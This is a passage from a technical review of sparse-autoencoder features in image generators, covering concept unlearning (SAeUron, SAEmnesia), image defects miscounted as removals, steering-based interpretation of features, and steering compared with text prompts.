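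One response is to edit in more places. Concept Steerers changes the encoded prompt that every block receives, and Lei and Yao use their shared dictionary to suppress a concept's features in several blocks and at many steps. The other is to set the feature below zero in a single block. A feature at zero adds nothing to the activation, but a negative one subtracts its decoder direction, which can cancel some of what other features and blocks contribute.

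### The SAeUron rule

Cywiński and Deja took the second approach in SAeUron. They used a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that the UnlearnCanvas team had fine-tuned on the benchmark's 20 kinds of object in 50 styles. To decide where to intervene, they skipped one cross-attention block at a time. Skipping up.1.2 removed the style almost completely. Skipping up.1.1 damaged objects more than skipping any other block, but the objects were still visible, so the rest of the network can draw an object without that block.

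They trained one SAE on each of these two blocks, using activations from all 50 denoising steps for 81,600 prompts. Each dictionary has 20,480 features, with 32 active at each cell of a 16 by 16 grid. To remove a concept $c$, they select features by the relative-share score and change the activation $z_i$ of each selected feature, cell by cell:

$$z_i'=\begin{cases}\gamma_c\,\mu_i(c)\,z_i & \text{if } z_i>\mu_i\\[2pt] z_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

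Here $\mu_i$ is the feature's average activation over all the validation data at that denoising step, $\mu_i(c)$ is its average on data with the concept, and $\gamma_c$ is a negative multiplier.

Suppose a bear feature averages 0.3 over all the data and 2 on bears, and $\gamma_c$ is −5. The edit changes nothing in a patch of sky where the feature is at 0.2. On the bear's face, where the feature is at 3, the new value is $-5\times2\times3=-30$, so the edit subtracts 33 times the decoder direction from the activation. The threshold takes the place of a mask, because the feature's activation shows where the bear is.

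Cywiński and Deja's formula multiplies by the average activation, although they describe the multiplier as normalized by it. If one feature's activations are typically twice as large as another's, its edited value is four times as large. This may be one reason they had to tune $\gamma_c$ for each object, with final values from −1 to −30. For styles, −1 worked throughout with a single feature at each step, while objects needed 1.9 features on average.

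### Scores on UnlearnCanvas

The benchmark's prompts all have the form "An image of [object] in [style] style", and trained classifiers label the object and the style in each picture. As in Baker's tests, the removal score is the share of pictures in which the classifier doesn't recognize the target. Two more scores measure how often the classifiers still recognize everything else. If the target is bears, one score covers the remaining 19 objects and the other covers the styles.

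| SAeUron's task | Target removed | Others of the same kind kept | Other kind kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a style | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| Remove an object | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% |

SAeUron averaged 97.9% across the three style scores, the best of ten methods; the next best averaged 91.2%. For objects, it averaged 83.7%, second to SalUn, which retrains selected weights of the generator and averaged 94.3%. These averages are less impressive than they look, because two of the three scores are high when the generator is left unchanged. A method that did nothing would average about 67%.

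The object scores also depend heavily on tuning. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *SAEmnesia*, ran SAeUron's released code and measured 87.2% removal with 74.1% of styles kept. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, list 78.8% removal with 95.6% of styles kept. Cywiński and Deja chose multipliers of −5 for bears and −30 for frogs, but Cassano and colleagues give these two values the other way round.

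Removing a concept harms other content partly because related concepts share features. Kim and colleagues tested this by removing a combination such as dogs in cartoon style, which should leave cartoon flowers and ink drawings of dogs intact. SAeUron removed the combination in 63% of cases but scored only 17% for keeping the style consistent in related pictures. Kim and colleagues then trained an SAE with an extra objective that makes feature activations more similar for pictures with the same label and less similar for pictures with different labels. This raised removal to 94% and style consistency to 93%, but the method needs labelled training data.

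Removing several concepts at once needs no further training, because the software applies the rule to each concept's features in turn. Cywiński and Deja removed six styles one after another and kept far more of the generator's other abilities than competing methods did. However, the SAE needs to be trained on the concepts to remove them reliably. When they trained one on only half of the styles, it removed 99.8% of those styles but 51% of the rest. Removing a style that was missing from the training data also did more harm to the other styles.

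### Training one feature per concept

SAEmnesia tries to prevent the splitting that makes objects hard to remove. Cassano and colleagues start from an ordinary SAE and assign each of the benchmark's 70 objects and styles to the feature with the highest relative-share score. They then continue training with labels taken from the prompts. The main addition to the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(v_c)$$

where $v_c$ is the assigned feature's value before the TopK step and $\sigma$ maps it to a number between 0 and 1. The term falls from 0.69 when $v_c=0$ to 0.05 when $v_c=3$, so training raises the feature whenever the concept is present. Other terms penalize total activation and discourage object features from rising and falling together with style features. Only the penalty on total activation works against other features carrying part of the same concept, so the loss encourages a single feature per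 concept without guaranteeing it.

For flowers, the highest relative-share score rose from 0.017 to 0.040. Object removal improved to 94.7%, with 91.4% of other objects and 88.5% of styles kept. All three results are better than SAeUron's in the same tests, but their average, 91.5%, is still below SalUn's. Tuning also requires testing far fewer settings. SAeUron's search covers 210 combinations per concept (seven multipliers and 30 possible numbers of features), while SAEmnesia's covers only the seven multipliers.

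SAEmnesia's advantage over SAeUron grew when Cassano and colleagues removed nine objects in succession. It reached 92.4% removal, compared with 64% for SAeUron. But it kept only 60.9% of everything else, and SAeUron kept 48.4%, so removing many objects did serious damage with both methods.

Similar concepts can still share a feature, because the extra training separates objects from styles but not objects from one another. Cats and dogs had the same top feature at ten denoising steps, as many as before that training. In a preliminary test on SDXL Turbo, SAEmnesia removed 63.6% of target objects but kept only 45.2% of the others. The average is 54.4%, slightly above the 50% that an unmodified generator would score. The SDXL Turbo scores are less reliable because the benchmark's classifiers were trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5 images.

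### Suppressing styles in diffusion transformers

SAeUron and SAEmnesia were both trained on data that named the benchmark's styles. Xu and colleagues tried a version of the SAeUron rule with their general-purpose D-Scope dictionaries, using one feature per style and the equivalent of $\gamma_c=-1$. The benchmark's style classifier recognized only about 10% of the styles in pictures from SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, so Xu and colleagues trained new classifiers and kept the ten styles that these recognized reliably.

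For each style they generated 40 pictures with the matching feature suppressed, and 40 in which they applied another style's feature, threshold and scale.

| Generator | Style suppressed, matching feature | Style suppressed, mismatched feature | Other styles kept | Objects kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 53.8% | 3.5% | 96.4% | 92.5% |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 44.0% | 1.2% | 94.9% | 97.0% |

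The figures for the mismatched edits match the classifiers' error rates on unedited pictures (3.5% and about 1.2%), so those edits had no measurable effect. The threshold probably explains this, since a Van Gogh feature that is inactive in a mosaic never triggers an edit. The comparison is good evidence that the features are active in the right pictures. It is weaker evidence that their decoder directions are special. Testing that would require subtracting a random direction of the same size from the same cells.

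The results also varied widely between styles, which the averages don't show. On SANA-Sprint, the method suppressed Mosaic, Pencil Drawing and Van Gogh in every picture, but Neon Lines in only 2.5% and Pop Art in 5%. On Nitro-1-PixArt, it suppressed Neon Lines in 90% of pictures and Pop Art in 92.5%, but Mosaic in only 32.5%. Success with a style therefore seems to depend on whether the particular dictionary has a good feature for it.

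For each generator, Xu and colleagues chose the best of 15 dictionaries, requiring at least 90% retention on average. They made this choice on the same pictures they report, so a fresh test would probably give somewhat lower figures. Without the retention requirement, the figures would have been much higher. One SANA-Sprint dictionary reached 89% suppression, but it kept only 52.6% of other styles, and even its mismatched edits "suppressed" the target in 49.5% of pictures.

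### Damaged pictures that count as removals

A classifier can fail to recognize a bear because the bear is gone or because the picture is ruined. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the picture is ruined. A vision-language model checked for defects such as large grey blobs, nearly uniform pictures and ghostly silhouettes, and found them in 2% of unedited pictures, 57% of those edited with SAeUron and 49.8% of those edited with SAEmnesia.

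Human annotators saw defects in SAEmnesia's pictures more often than the model, which had flagged 39.5% of them. In a sample of 150 pictures, a majority of the 18 annotators saw defects in 90.7% of SAEmnesia's pictures and in none of the unedited ones.

The large negative multiplier is the likely cause of the damage. Activations in this layer normally have a length of around 100, but some of the edited ones reached 1,000. The formula that Cassano and colleagues give for SAeUron leaves out the reconstruction error, which Cywiński and Deja say they preserve. If the tests also left it out, that accounts for some of the damage.

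Their alternative uses the SAE only to find the object. In each cell where one of the concept's features is above its average, the software replaces the whole activation vector with one from a randomly chosen cell where none of those features is above average. It does the same for the neighbouring cells, because the object's influence spreads beyond the cells where its features are clearly active. When the neighbouring cells were left unchanged, removal with SAeUron's features fell to 49%.

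| Method | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept | Pictures with defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 87.2% | 85.6% | 74.1% | 57.0% |
| SAeUron's features, cells replaced | 85.4% | 81.1% | 86.6% | 16.3% |
| SAEmnesia | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% | 49.8% |
| SAEmnesia's features, cells replaced | 91.4% | 91.9% | 98.0% | 15.5% |

Replacement is two or three points worse at removal but ruins far fewer pictures. The features are evidently good at detecting content, even though turning them down is a poor way to remove it. Replacement does not work for everything, however. With SAeUron's features, 52.9% of the pictures with dogs removed still had defects, hardly fewer than before.

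A low count of detected nudity can be misleading, because a grey picture with no nudity in it also counts as a success. In 4,703 pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a detector found 743 exposed body parts without any edit. The count fell to 18 with SAeUron, which edited 205 features, to 47 with SAEmnesia's single nudity feature, and to 9 with two SAEmnesia features. But Cassano and colleagues found defects in 98% of the pictures edited with the single feature.

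Tests with adversarial prompts have a similar problem. Such prompts barely affected SAeUron's style removal, but its object removal score fell from 83.7% to 34.2%, and SAEmnesia's fell from 97.6% to 57.5%. Cywiński and Deja attribute most of SAeUron's fall to the classifier. If the object is gone and nothing has replaced it, the classifier's label is almost random, and the attack counts as a success whenever that label happens to match the target. They found that the pictures' CLIP similarity to the object's name rose only from 0.233 to 0.240.

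The same objection applies to the removal scores. A classifier guessing at random among 20 objects would miss the target 95% of the time, so a generator that produced only noise would score 95% for removal. The classifier also mislabels styles. Xu and colleagues show pictures where brushwork or mosaic tiles are still plainly visible but the classifier named a different style.

### Concepts that stay in the weights

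All these edits work only while the SAE is running. The generator's weights do not change, and Cassano and colleagues note that detaching SAEmnesia restores the original model exactly. This suits a company that runs a generator on its own servers and wants to switch filters on and off. The edits offer no protection once the weights are public, because anyone can run the generator without the SAE. *PEAK* (2026) aims to turn SAE features into a permanent change to the model, an approach it describes as largely unexplored.

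Changing the weights may not fully remove a concept either. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) assumes that some information about a concept can survive erasure, particularly when a method guides the model away from the concept. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) uses SAEs to look for this information. It compares how features respond to the concept before and after erasure, then tests whether steering along their directions can bring the concept back. If steering could not bring it back, that would be stronger evidence of removal than a classifier's failure to recognize the object in ordinary pictures.

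## What an intervention shows about a feature's meaning

The images in which a feature is most active show what triggers it, while an intervention shows what the rest of the network does when the feature is on. An SAE learns only to reconstruct activations, so its training doesn't force a feature's effects to match its triggers.

### Detecting something and producing it

The clearest measurements of this gap come from language models. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) sampled 100 features from every layer of two versions of Google's Gemma 2. For each feature, they listed the 20 words its decoder direction favours most when fed directly into the model's output step.

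They then gave each feature two scores. The input score is the share of its most activating words that appear on the list. For the output score, they turned the feature up strongly after the neutral opening "In my experience," and found the listed word that the model now ranked highest. With $r$ as that word's rank, $p$ as its probability and $|V|$ as the size of the vocabulary, they computed

$$P=\left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

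with and without the edit. The output score is the difference.

A feature in layer 8 that is active on the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. At high strength, it made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

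Most features in the first half of the network had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and few features anywhere scored high on both. Arad and colleagues then discarded features with low output scores and repeated part of AxBench. The average steering score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. They describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but that is relative to AxBench's published scores, which were lower than the scores in their own run before they discarded any features. Discarding features improved the scores in their own run by factors of 1.9 and 1.2.

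The gap between what a feature detects and what it promotes could be smaller in an image generator than in a language model. A language model predicts the next word, so a feature that detects "primary" may well promote "school". A denoiser's output at each position describes the same part of the picture as its input, so a fur feature can both detect fur and help to draw it. However, a feature in a late block may only detect what earlier blocks have already determined.

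### How many features can steer

Kulkarni and colleagues measured both properties in vision models. Besides the image generator UnCLIP, they tested two versions of the chatbot LLaVA. A feature again counts as interpretable or steerable if it scores above average, and the table shows how often a feature can steer, depending on whether it is interpretable:

| System | Steerable, among interpretable features | Steerable, among the rest |
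|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with a CLIP encoder | 49% | 41% |
| LLaVA with a DINOv2 encoder | 46% | 42% |
| UnCLIP | 45% | 58% |

How easily a feature can be named is therefore a poor guide to whether it can steer. The small positive link in the chatbots may come from how the test works. Kulkarni and colleagues increased a feature's activation while the chatbot processed a white image, asked for a one-word description, and compared the answer with the feature's label. A feature with a wrong label fails this test however clear its effect is. In the UnCLIP test, which did not use the label, the link was reversed.

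The share of features that count as useful also depends heavily on the cut-off. In the CLIP version of LLaVA, 18.8% of features were above average on both measures. When Kulkarni and colleagues lowered the steering cut-off to the average score of CLIP's own neurons, the share rose to 29.1%, and 73% of all features counted as steerable.

A similar caution applies to the 11% of features that met the stricter test in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*. Neurons passed that test about as often as SAE features did. The SAE's advantage was having far more features than the layer had neurons. A sampled quarter of the features could steer CLIP towards about 550 of the 5,000 vocabulary words, and a sampled quarter of the neurons towards about 50.

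That test also doesn't measure how the promoted words are related. A feature that promoted "carrot" and "organization" equally would score as well as one that promoted two synonyms. According to the study, a feature may have no clear effect because CLIP doesn't use it, because other features need to be active too, or because the vocabulary lacks a word for what it does.

### Redrawing a photograph with more or less of a feature

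Shares like these don't show what an individual feature means. In one example from Gu and colleagues, the photographs that most activate a feature show birds with pale tail feathers. The feature could represent the tail's colour, pose or prominence, or the fact that the bird is flying. When the researchers turned the feature up and redrew the photograph, the tail became whiter, which suggests that the feature represents colour.

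RecSAEI rescales the feature in the patch vectors of a vision encoder, either DINOv3 or SigLIP 2, and redraws the picture with a trained decoder. The new picture therefore shows what the edited vectors encode. An edit inside a denoiser instead tests how the generator itself uses the feature.

To find out whether these pictures help people or models understand a feature, Gu and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, guess which of two similar photographs activated the feature more. They chose 1,000 features for each encoder on each of four image collections (two of birds, one of cars, and ImageNet). For each feature they found five pairs of photographs, where one photograph activated the feature strongly and the other weakly. The model saw some evidence about the feature and then guessed. The table gives the share of correct guesses, where chance is 50%.

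| Evidence shown | Birds (NABirds), DINOv3 | Cars, SigLIP 2 | ImageNet, DINOv3 | Average of all eight settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A written description | 62.8% | 61.4% | 74.1% | 63.6% |
| Top images | 66.3% | 65.5% | 74.7% | 66.8% |
| Top images and redrawn pictures | 68.2% | 66.0% | 71.4% | 67.5% |
| Top and bottom images | 73.0% | 69.4% | 76.9% | 71.7% |
| Top and bottom images and redrawn pictures | 74.8% | 71.0% | 76.2% | 72.7% |

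Adding the redrawn pictures to top and bottom images helped in seven of the eight settings. The gain averaged one percentage point, compared with five for adding bottom images, which require no intervention. With 5,000 pairs per setting, some of the individual gains are small enough to be due to chance, so the consistency across settings is better evidence than any single gain.

The game is also a demanding test for interventions because it is about what activates the feature. A redrawn picture could show the feature's effect perfectly and still produce no gain if something other than that effect activates the feature. Any gain therefore suggests that activation and effect are related in these encoders.

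In a smaller test on birds, redrawn pictures raised GPT-5.6-Terra's accuracy from 69.4% to 72.9% when it saw the images directly. They made almost no difference when it had to summarize the same evidence in a sentence and guess from that, with accuracy going from 67.3% to 67.1%. A short label such as "white tail" may leave out the detail that the intervention reveals.

### When the feature does not respond as intended

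Gu and colleagues also checked whether a redrawn picture contained more of the feature. They ran the picture through the encoder again and compared the feature's activation with its value for an unedited redrawing. For patch features, the activation moved in the intended direction in 64.4% of cases. Random changes would do so at most half the time, because the test counts no change as a failure.

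This check can fail for reasons unrelated to the feature's meaning. The decoder may not render the change, or the encoder may represent the new image differently. Gu and colleagues attribute the errors to the limits of current SAEs and decoders.

The results were better for features of the encoder's summary vector, which describes the whole image. These moved as intended in 87.0% of cases. The decoder can't read the summary vector, so Gu and colleagues changed such a feature indirectly, through the patch features that contribute to it. They scored each patch feature $k$ by

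$$\sigma_k=\sum_p\left|z_{p,k}\;g_p^\top d_k\right|$$

where $z_{p,k}$ is its activation at patch $p$, $d_k$ is its decoder direction, and $g_p$ is the gradient, which gives the effect on the target of a small change at that patch. They then combined the decoder directions of the features with the highest scores.

The two percentages are hard to compare because one comes from changing a single feature and the other from changing a group of features chosen for their effect on the target.

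The score is high only for features that are both active in the picture and influential. When Gu and colleagues ranked features by influence alone, 96% of the top 128 were inactive in the patches being edited. The edits worked slightly better at small strengths, but their effect peaked sooner and they changed other features more. Knowing what a feature does is not enough to choose it well if it is inactive in the picture.

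### A diagonal that steering did not draw

One can also search for a picture that activates a feature as strongly as possible, rather than turning the feature up and looking at the result. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) did this in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* for the SAE that SAeUron uses on block up.1.1 of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They run a latent image through the denoiser and calculate how to change it to make the chosen feature more active. After 100 changes, they decode the latent image into a picture.

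For one feature, the training pictures with the highest activation shared no object, but their compositions all ran from top left to bottom right. Pictures optimized for the feature showed colourful strokes in the same direction, at several denoising steps and with different random seeds. When Szokalski and Modrzejewski steered with the feature instead, they got grey-beige pictures with no consistent diagonal. Steering with a feature for human figures gave mostly plain grey-blue pictures, although optimization had produced recognizable figures.

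The methods test different things, so both results could be correct. The feature may detect diagonal compositions without being able to create them. Steering was also poorly suited to this feature, because it adds the same vector at every position, whereas a diagonal requires positions to differ. RIEBench's edits failed to change poses for much the same reason.

The choice of layer may have contributed. Block up.1.1 is in the enlarging half of the U-Net, where a composition feature might only reflect a layout that earlier blocks produced. But another feature in the same block produced a clear picture of flowers when turned up, so features there can create content.

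The diagonal feature may also have needed a different steering strength. Szokalski and Modrzejewski multiplied each feature's highest activation by 500, while Daujotas used 7.5 for the icons. They chose 500 by looking at a few of the first 30 features. The best values for those features ranged from 100 to 1,000, and the diagonal feature was not among them. A much lower value might not have helped, since most of the features they tried had no visible effect below 500.

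Gu and colleagues got more informative pictures, but they used a different network, made changes of at most four times the existing activation, and kept the feature's pattern across the picture. Comparing the two studies can't show which of these differences explains the better results. A useful test would be to rescale the diagonal feature by modest amounts in a picture that already has a strong diagonal.

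The optimized pictures have weaknesses too. Szokalski and Modrzejewski started each search from a steered picture, because starting from random noise gave only noise for every feature they tried. The method therefore depended on steered pictures that were uninformative to look at. The finished pictures also pushed the diagonal feature beyond its normal range, activating it at 7 to 10.6 compared with a usual maximum of 3 to 4. The researchers themselves judged that these pictures show diagonals, without a blind test.

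### Effects that depend on the scene

Some features look different depending on the subject they are applied to. Goodfire found one in SDXL Turbo's composition block that it calls "hands on face in distress". Applied to a monkey, the feature made the face look agitated and raised the paws to the face. Applied to a character from the game Minecraft, it raised the character's block-shaped arms. Neither subject gained human hands, so the feature seems to represent the gesture, with the rest of the scene determining the kind of body.

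Another feature represents squaring up to fight. When a user painted it only in the space between two animals, the animals turned to face each other and bared their teeth. An icon of a single subject could not show this change in how the animals related to each other. This dependence on context is less welcome in the FLUX anime feature, which worked on "A cartoon" but not on "A person".

The rest of the network also fills in details that the feature doesn't specify. When a prompt names a particular person, Goodfire finds that the composition block uses general features for human faces, and later blocks add what makes the face recognizable. An icon for such a general feature will still show a specific face, because the generator produces a complete image. Comparing icons made from several random seeds can separate the feature's contribution from the generator's. Goodfire does this when it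 labels features, giving Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet three icons of each one.

Using several seeds does not help with features that represent position, such as one of Goodfire's that is active only in the four corners of a picture. A generator cannot draw the edge of a picture by itself, so the icons and automatic labels of such features are often meaningless or misleading. A map of where these features are active is far more informative than the effect of setting them.

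### Describing a feature from a blank image

A language model can also describe a feature's effect without anyone generating a picture. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) do this with Gemma 3 and InternVL3, which take images as input. They give the model a plain white image, add one feature's decoder direction at every position in its vision encoder, and ask what the image highlights. They use the answer as the feature's description.

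Descriptions were tested by generating pictures from them with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and measuring how strongly the feature responded. The table gives the probability that the feature was more active on one of these pictures than on a random photograph. Heatmaps on the top images marked where the feature was active.

| SAE | Described from steering | Described from top images | Described from both |
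|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, middle layer | 0.675 | 0.791 | 0.838 |
| Gemma 3, later layer | 0.773 | 0.857 | 0.908 |
| InternVL3, middle layer | 0.655 | 0.775 | 0.833 |

Steering alone gave worse descriptions than top images, but combining the two gave the best descriptions every time. This agrees with the results from Gu and colleagues, and both tests are biased toward descriptions of what activates a feature.

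Ferrando and colleagues repeated the procedure with random vectors of the same length, a control that most steering studies lack. The random vectors scored 0.439, slightly below the chance level of 0.5, while real features scored 0.691 on the same sample. The descriptions therefore depend on the features' particular directions, not just on the size of the disturbance.

They also found a feature whose top images were misleading. Given those images, the model described a bird on a branch among blossoms. With steering, it described a dense tangle of thin branches, which fits the feature better. Birds and branches often appear together, so the top images alone could not show which one the feature represented.

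To see how common such errors are, Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features for which the two methods differed most in how well the description matched the feature's active region. In Gemma 3, the descriptions based on top images wrongly described a background feature as an animal in 125 cases. Because of how these features were selected, the rate among ordinary features is probably much lower. Hiding the patches where the feature was inactive cut the number to 23 without any steering.

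A blank image can also mislead researchers. When Ferrando and colleagues gave the largest Gemma 3 model a white image with no feature added, the model described a stylized bird in flight. The two smaller models correctly called the image blank. Without this check, researchers could have attributed the bird to whichever feature they tested next.

Comparing the two kinds of description can help catch mistakes. Where they agreed, the description from top images generally also scored better in tests with generated pictures. Checking for agreement is an easy way to decide which labels in a large dictionary to trust, though features that detect one thing and produce another will fail this check even if both descriptions are right.

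### What an extreme value can show

Many of these experiments set features far outside their normal range, which changes what they measure. For example, the toy activation $(2,1,1)$ starts at an angle of 55 degrees to the decoder direction $(0,\,0.6,\,0.8)$. Clamping the feature to 6 reduces the angle to 19 degrees, and adding 100 times the decoder direction reduces it to about 1 degree.

Transformers rescale each activation vector to a standard size before a layer uses it, so a vector's direction matters more than its length. After the largest edit, the direction is nearly the same for every picture. *Steering CLIP’s vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* reports that raising features beyond 150 made no further difference, as one would expect if the feature already determined almost all of the vector's direction.

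If setting a feature makes a robin appear in the image, the edit can show that the later layers turn the feature's direction into a robin. This is causal evidence, especially if random directions of the same length don't have a similar effect. It does not show that the feature helps to draw robins in images generated without the edit.

Suppose the feature never rises above 3 in normal use, and a later layer responds to it by

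$$\max(0,\;z-5)$$

The response is zero at every normal value of $z$. At 7.5 times the normal maximum, $z$ is 22.5 and the response is 17.5. The icon would then show a clear robin, even though the feature contributes nothing through this route when the generator generates a robin without intervention.

An extreme value can also hide an effect that exists at lower strengths. Gu and colleagues compared their groups of SAE features with a dense direction that follows the gradient of the target feature. With an edit size equal to 1% of the combined size of all the patch vectors, the dense direction raised the target by 181 inside the encoder and by 29 when they encoded the redrawn picture. At 3%, it raised the target by 343 inside the encoder, but the redrawn picture collapsed and the target fell by 19 there. A group of 256 SAE features, also at 3%, raised the target by 100 inside the encoder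 and by 34 in the redrawn picture.

Someone who saw only the collapsed picture might conclude that the direction had no useful meaning, even though the edit looked very successful inside the encoder.

Smaller edits are better evidence of what a feature does in ordinary use. An experimenter can take pictures in which a feature is already active, halve its activation or set it to zero, and see what disappears. Gu and colleagues included both settings, along with doubling and quadrupling, but their 64.4% figure combines all of these settings, so it doesn't show how reliable the edits are within the normal range. Switching a feature off can understate its role if, as in the removal experiments, other features supply the same content.

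Another option is to raise a feature gradually and record where its effect first appears. If the robin appears below the highest activation seen in real pictures, the feature probably helps draw robins in normal use. If it appears only at several times that level, the icon may show an ability that the generator never uses. A rater saw a clear effect in 88% of Daujotas's icons, but the icons used only one setting, so they don't show which case applies.

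## Feature steering compared with text prompts

Feature steering takes more setup than prompting because it requires a trained SAE and access to the generator's activations. Its advocates say the extra work is worthwhile because some visual properties are hard to put into words and a small change in wording can change the whole image. They add that users can strengthen a feature gradually and in one part of the image, which they can't do with a prompt.

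### Properties that are hard to name

A prompt such as "soft evening light from the left" fits thousands of different pictures, so a user with one of them in mind may try many phrasings without getting it. With a dictionary of features, the user can choose visually instead.

Some evidence suggests that dictionaries contain properties that are hard to put into words. Daujotas found many features that visibly changed the picture but were hard to label, as did Surkov and colleagues. Gu and colleagues' redrawn pictures helped a language model when it saw them directly, but not when it had only a one-sentence summary.

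The labels may be poor only because the labeller was, and a stronger model might name many of these features. A feature without a name is also hard to find. D-Scope starts from a typed phrase, and the keyword search on Goodfire's map of 10,240 features searches the labels. Without words, the user has to browse, and in one of the dictionaries that Xu and colleagues trained, 16,232 features have a card of example patches. A practical alternative is to take a picture that already has the property and see which features are active in it, but the user could also give that picture to an image editor as a reference.

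The argument about gradual control is easier to accept. Kamenetsky and colleagues point out that a prompt can ask for "a slight smile" or "a wide grin", but there is no setting halfway between them. To get graded edits from the instruction-based editor Flux Kontext, they had a language model write three versions of each instruction. For laughter, the versions asked for the person to giggle, laugh, and laugh hysterically. The three steps may not be evenly spaced, and the rest of the picture may change from one to the next.

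### A rewritten prompt against a single feature

D-Scope's benchmark allows a direct comparison between changing the prompt and setting a feature. Each of its 1,000 cases has an original prompt and a rewritten one. In one case, the original asks for a single rose in a garden with morning dew, and the rewritten version asks for the rose to be in full bloom. The generator starts from the same random noise for both prompts.

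In the table, the gain is the rise in SigLIP 2 similarity to the request, and the outside change is LPIPS-out. Xu and colleagues report both measures for the rewritten prompt, the dense direction and every dictionary, but the table includes only the dictionary whose single features gave the highest average gain.

| Generator | Method | Gain | Outside change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | Rewritten prompt | 0.0379 | 0.393 |
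| SANA-Sprint | Dense direction | 0.0388 | 0.147 |
| SANA-Sprint | Best single feature | 0.0334 | 0.166 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | Rewritten prompt | 0.0364 | 0.290 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | Dense direction | 0.0290 | 0.060 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | Best single feature | 0.0226 | 0.054 |
| SANA | Rewritten prompt | 0.0393 | 0.421 |
| SANA | Dense direction | 0.0348 | 0.219 |
| SANA | Best single feature | 0.0300 | 0.242 |

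On SANA-Sprint, setting the feature achieves 88% of the gain from rewriting the prompt and causes 42% as much change to the rest of the picture. The figures are 76% and 57% on SANA, and 62% and 19% on Nitro-1-PixArt. Setting the feature is therefore better for a user who will accept a weaker edit to keep more of the rest of the picture unchanged.

Rewriting the prompt changes the surroundings by 0.29 to 0.42, even though the rewritten prompts differ from the originals only in how they describe one object and the noise is the same. These changes support the complaint about wording.

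However, the scoring puts the prompt at a disadvantage. Xu and colleagues crop both pictures to the same box, drawn around the object in the original and widened by 15% on each side. If the new prompt moves the rose to the left, part of it may fall outside the box, which lowers the gain and also counts as outside change. An edit that keeps the original prompt is less likely to move the object, so its score rarely suffers in this way.

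The comparison also uses one attempt per case for the prompt, but the best of ten for the feature and for the dense direction. A user who tried ten wordings and kept the best would presumably beat the single rewritten prompt too. The extra attempts may explain the dense direction's slight lead over the prompt on SANA-Sprint, which is smaller than the variation between random seeds.

The benchmark can't test the argument about hard-to-name properties, because each of its 100 targets is a phrase and a picture scores well by matching that phrase.

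### How much of this comes from the feature

The feature edit keeps the original prompt and adds a vector only inside the object's outline, so its results may differ from those of a rewritten prompt for reasons other than the feature. The dense direction is applied in the same way as the feature, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the choice of direction.

By that comparison, the SAE does little to keep the edit local. The dense direction changes the surroundings less than the best SAE feature does on SANA-Sprint and SANA, and slightly more on Nitro-1-PixArt. The dense direction also has a higher gain on all three models. RIEBench, which also applies its edits inside a mask, likewise found no significant difference between SAE features and dense steering in most categories.

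A fairer comparison would use a rewritten prompt that also applies only inside the outline. In a generator with cross-attention, positions inside the outline could attend to the new prompt while the others attend to the old one. Kamenetsky and colleagues describe two established ways to preserve the original picture when the text changes. One copies internal activations from the original generation into the new one, and the other adds only some noise to the original and denoises it again with the new text. Xu and colleagues compare D-Scope with neither, so the large difference in how much the picture changes outside the outline is between a masked edit and an unrestricted one.

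The SAE lets a user choose a direction without first generating a picture of the target. This saves little on a one-step generator, because the extra picture takes only one step and a user who can type "red dress" can usually write a prompt with a red dress in it. It saves more when generation is slow or when the generator fails to produce what the prompt requests.

A feature also comes with evidence that a person can check before generating an image. Each feature has 64 image patches, whereas a dense direction for SANA-Sprint is a list of 1,152 numbers. If the patches show dresses in every colour, the user knows that the feature is a poor choice for "red".

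Users can also monitor what the generator is drawing with a feature, which they can't do with a prompt. Xu and colleagues used pictures that people had labelled for nudity to select one feature in a SANA-Sprint dictionary. They then ranked 118 new pictures, from different scenes, by that feature's activation alone. The AUROC was 0.980, so a randomly chosen picture with nudity ranked above a randomly chosen picture without it 98% of the time. An ordinary image classifier can check the finished picture, but the feature's activation comes from calculations the generator already does.

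### What a dictionary leaves out

A user can prompt for anything the text encoder and generator have learned, but the features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary are fixed when training ends and are hard to predict. Goodfire expected to find only general features in SDXL Turbo's composition block. It found features for Munch's painting "The Scream", the Bitcoin logo, the Oval Office and Buzz Lightyear, but none for a whole cat's head, which a user can request with a text prompt.

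Retraining an SAE may not help someone who relies on a particular feature because, as Xu and colleagues note, SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points can learn different features.

Each dictionary also belongs to one layer of one model. Xu and colleagues trained each of theirs for 100,000 updates on batches of 4,096 activation vectors, about 410 million in total. They also reused the SANA-Sprint dictionaries on SANA, the slower model from which SANA-Sprint was distilled. With one of them, the gain fell from 0.0317 to 0.0288 and the outside change rose from 0.157 to 0.235. The dictionary is probably not the main reason for this rise, since a dense direction computed afresh on SANA also caused more outside change than on SANA-Sprint. But the two models are closely related, and an unrelated generator would need its own SAE.

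SAEs on a text encoder are more portable, and Kamenetsky and colleagues used the same edit directions in FLUX and in Stable Diffusion 3.5.

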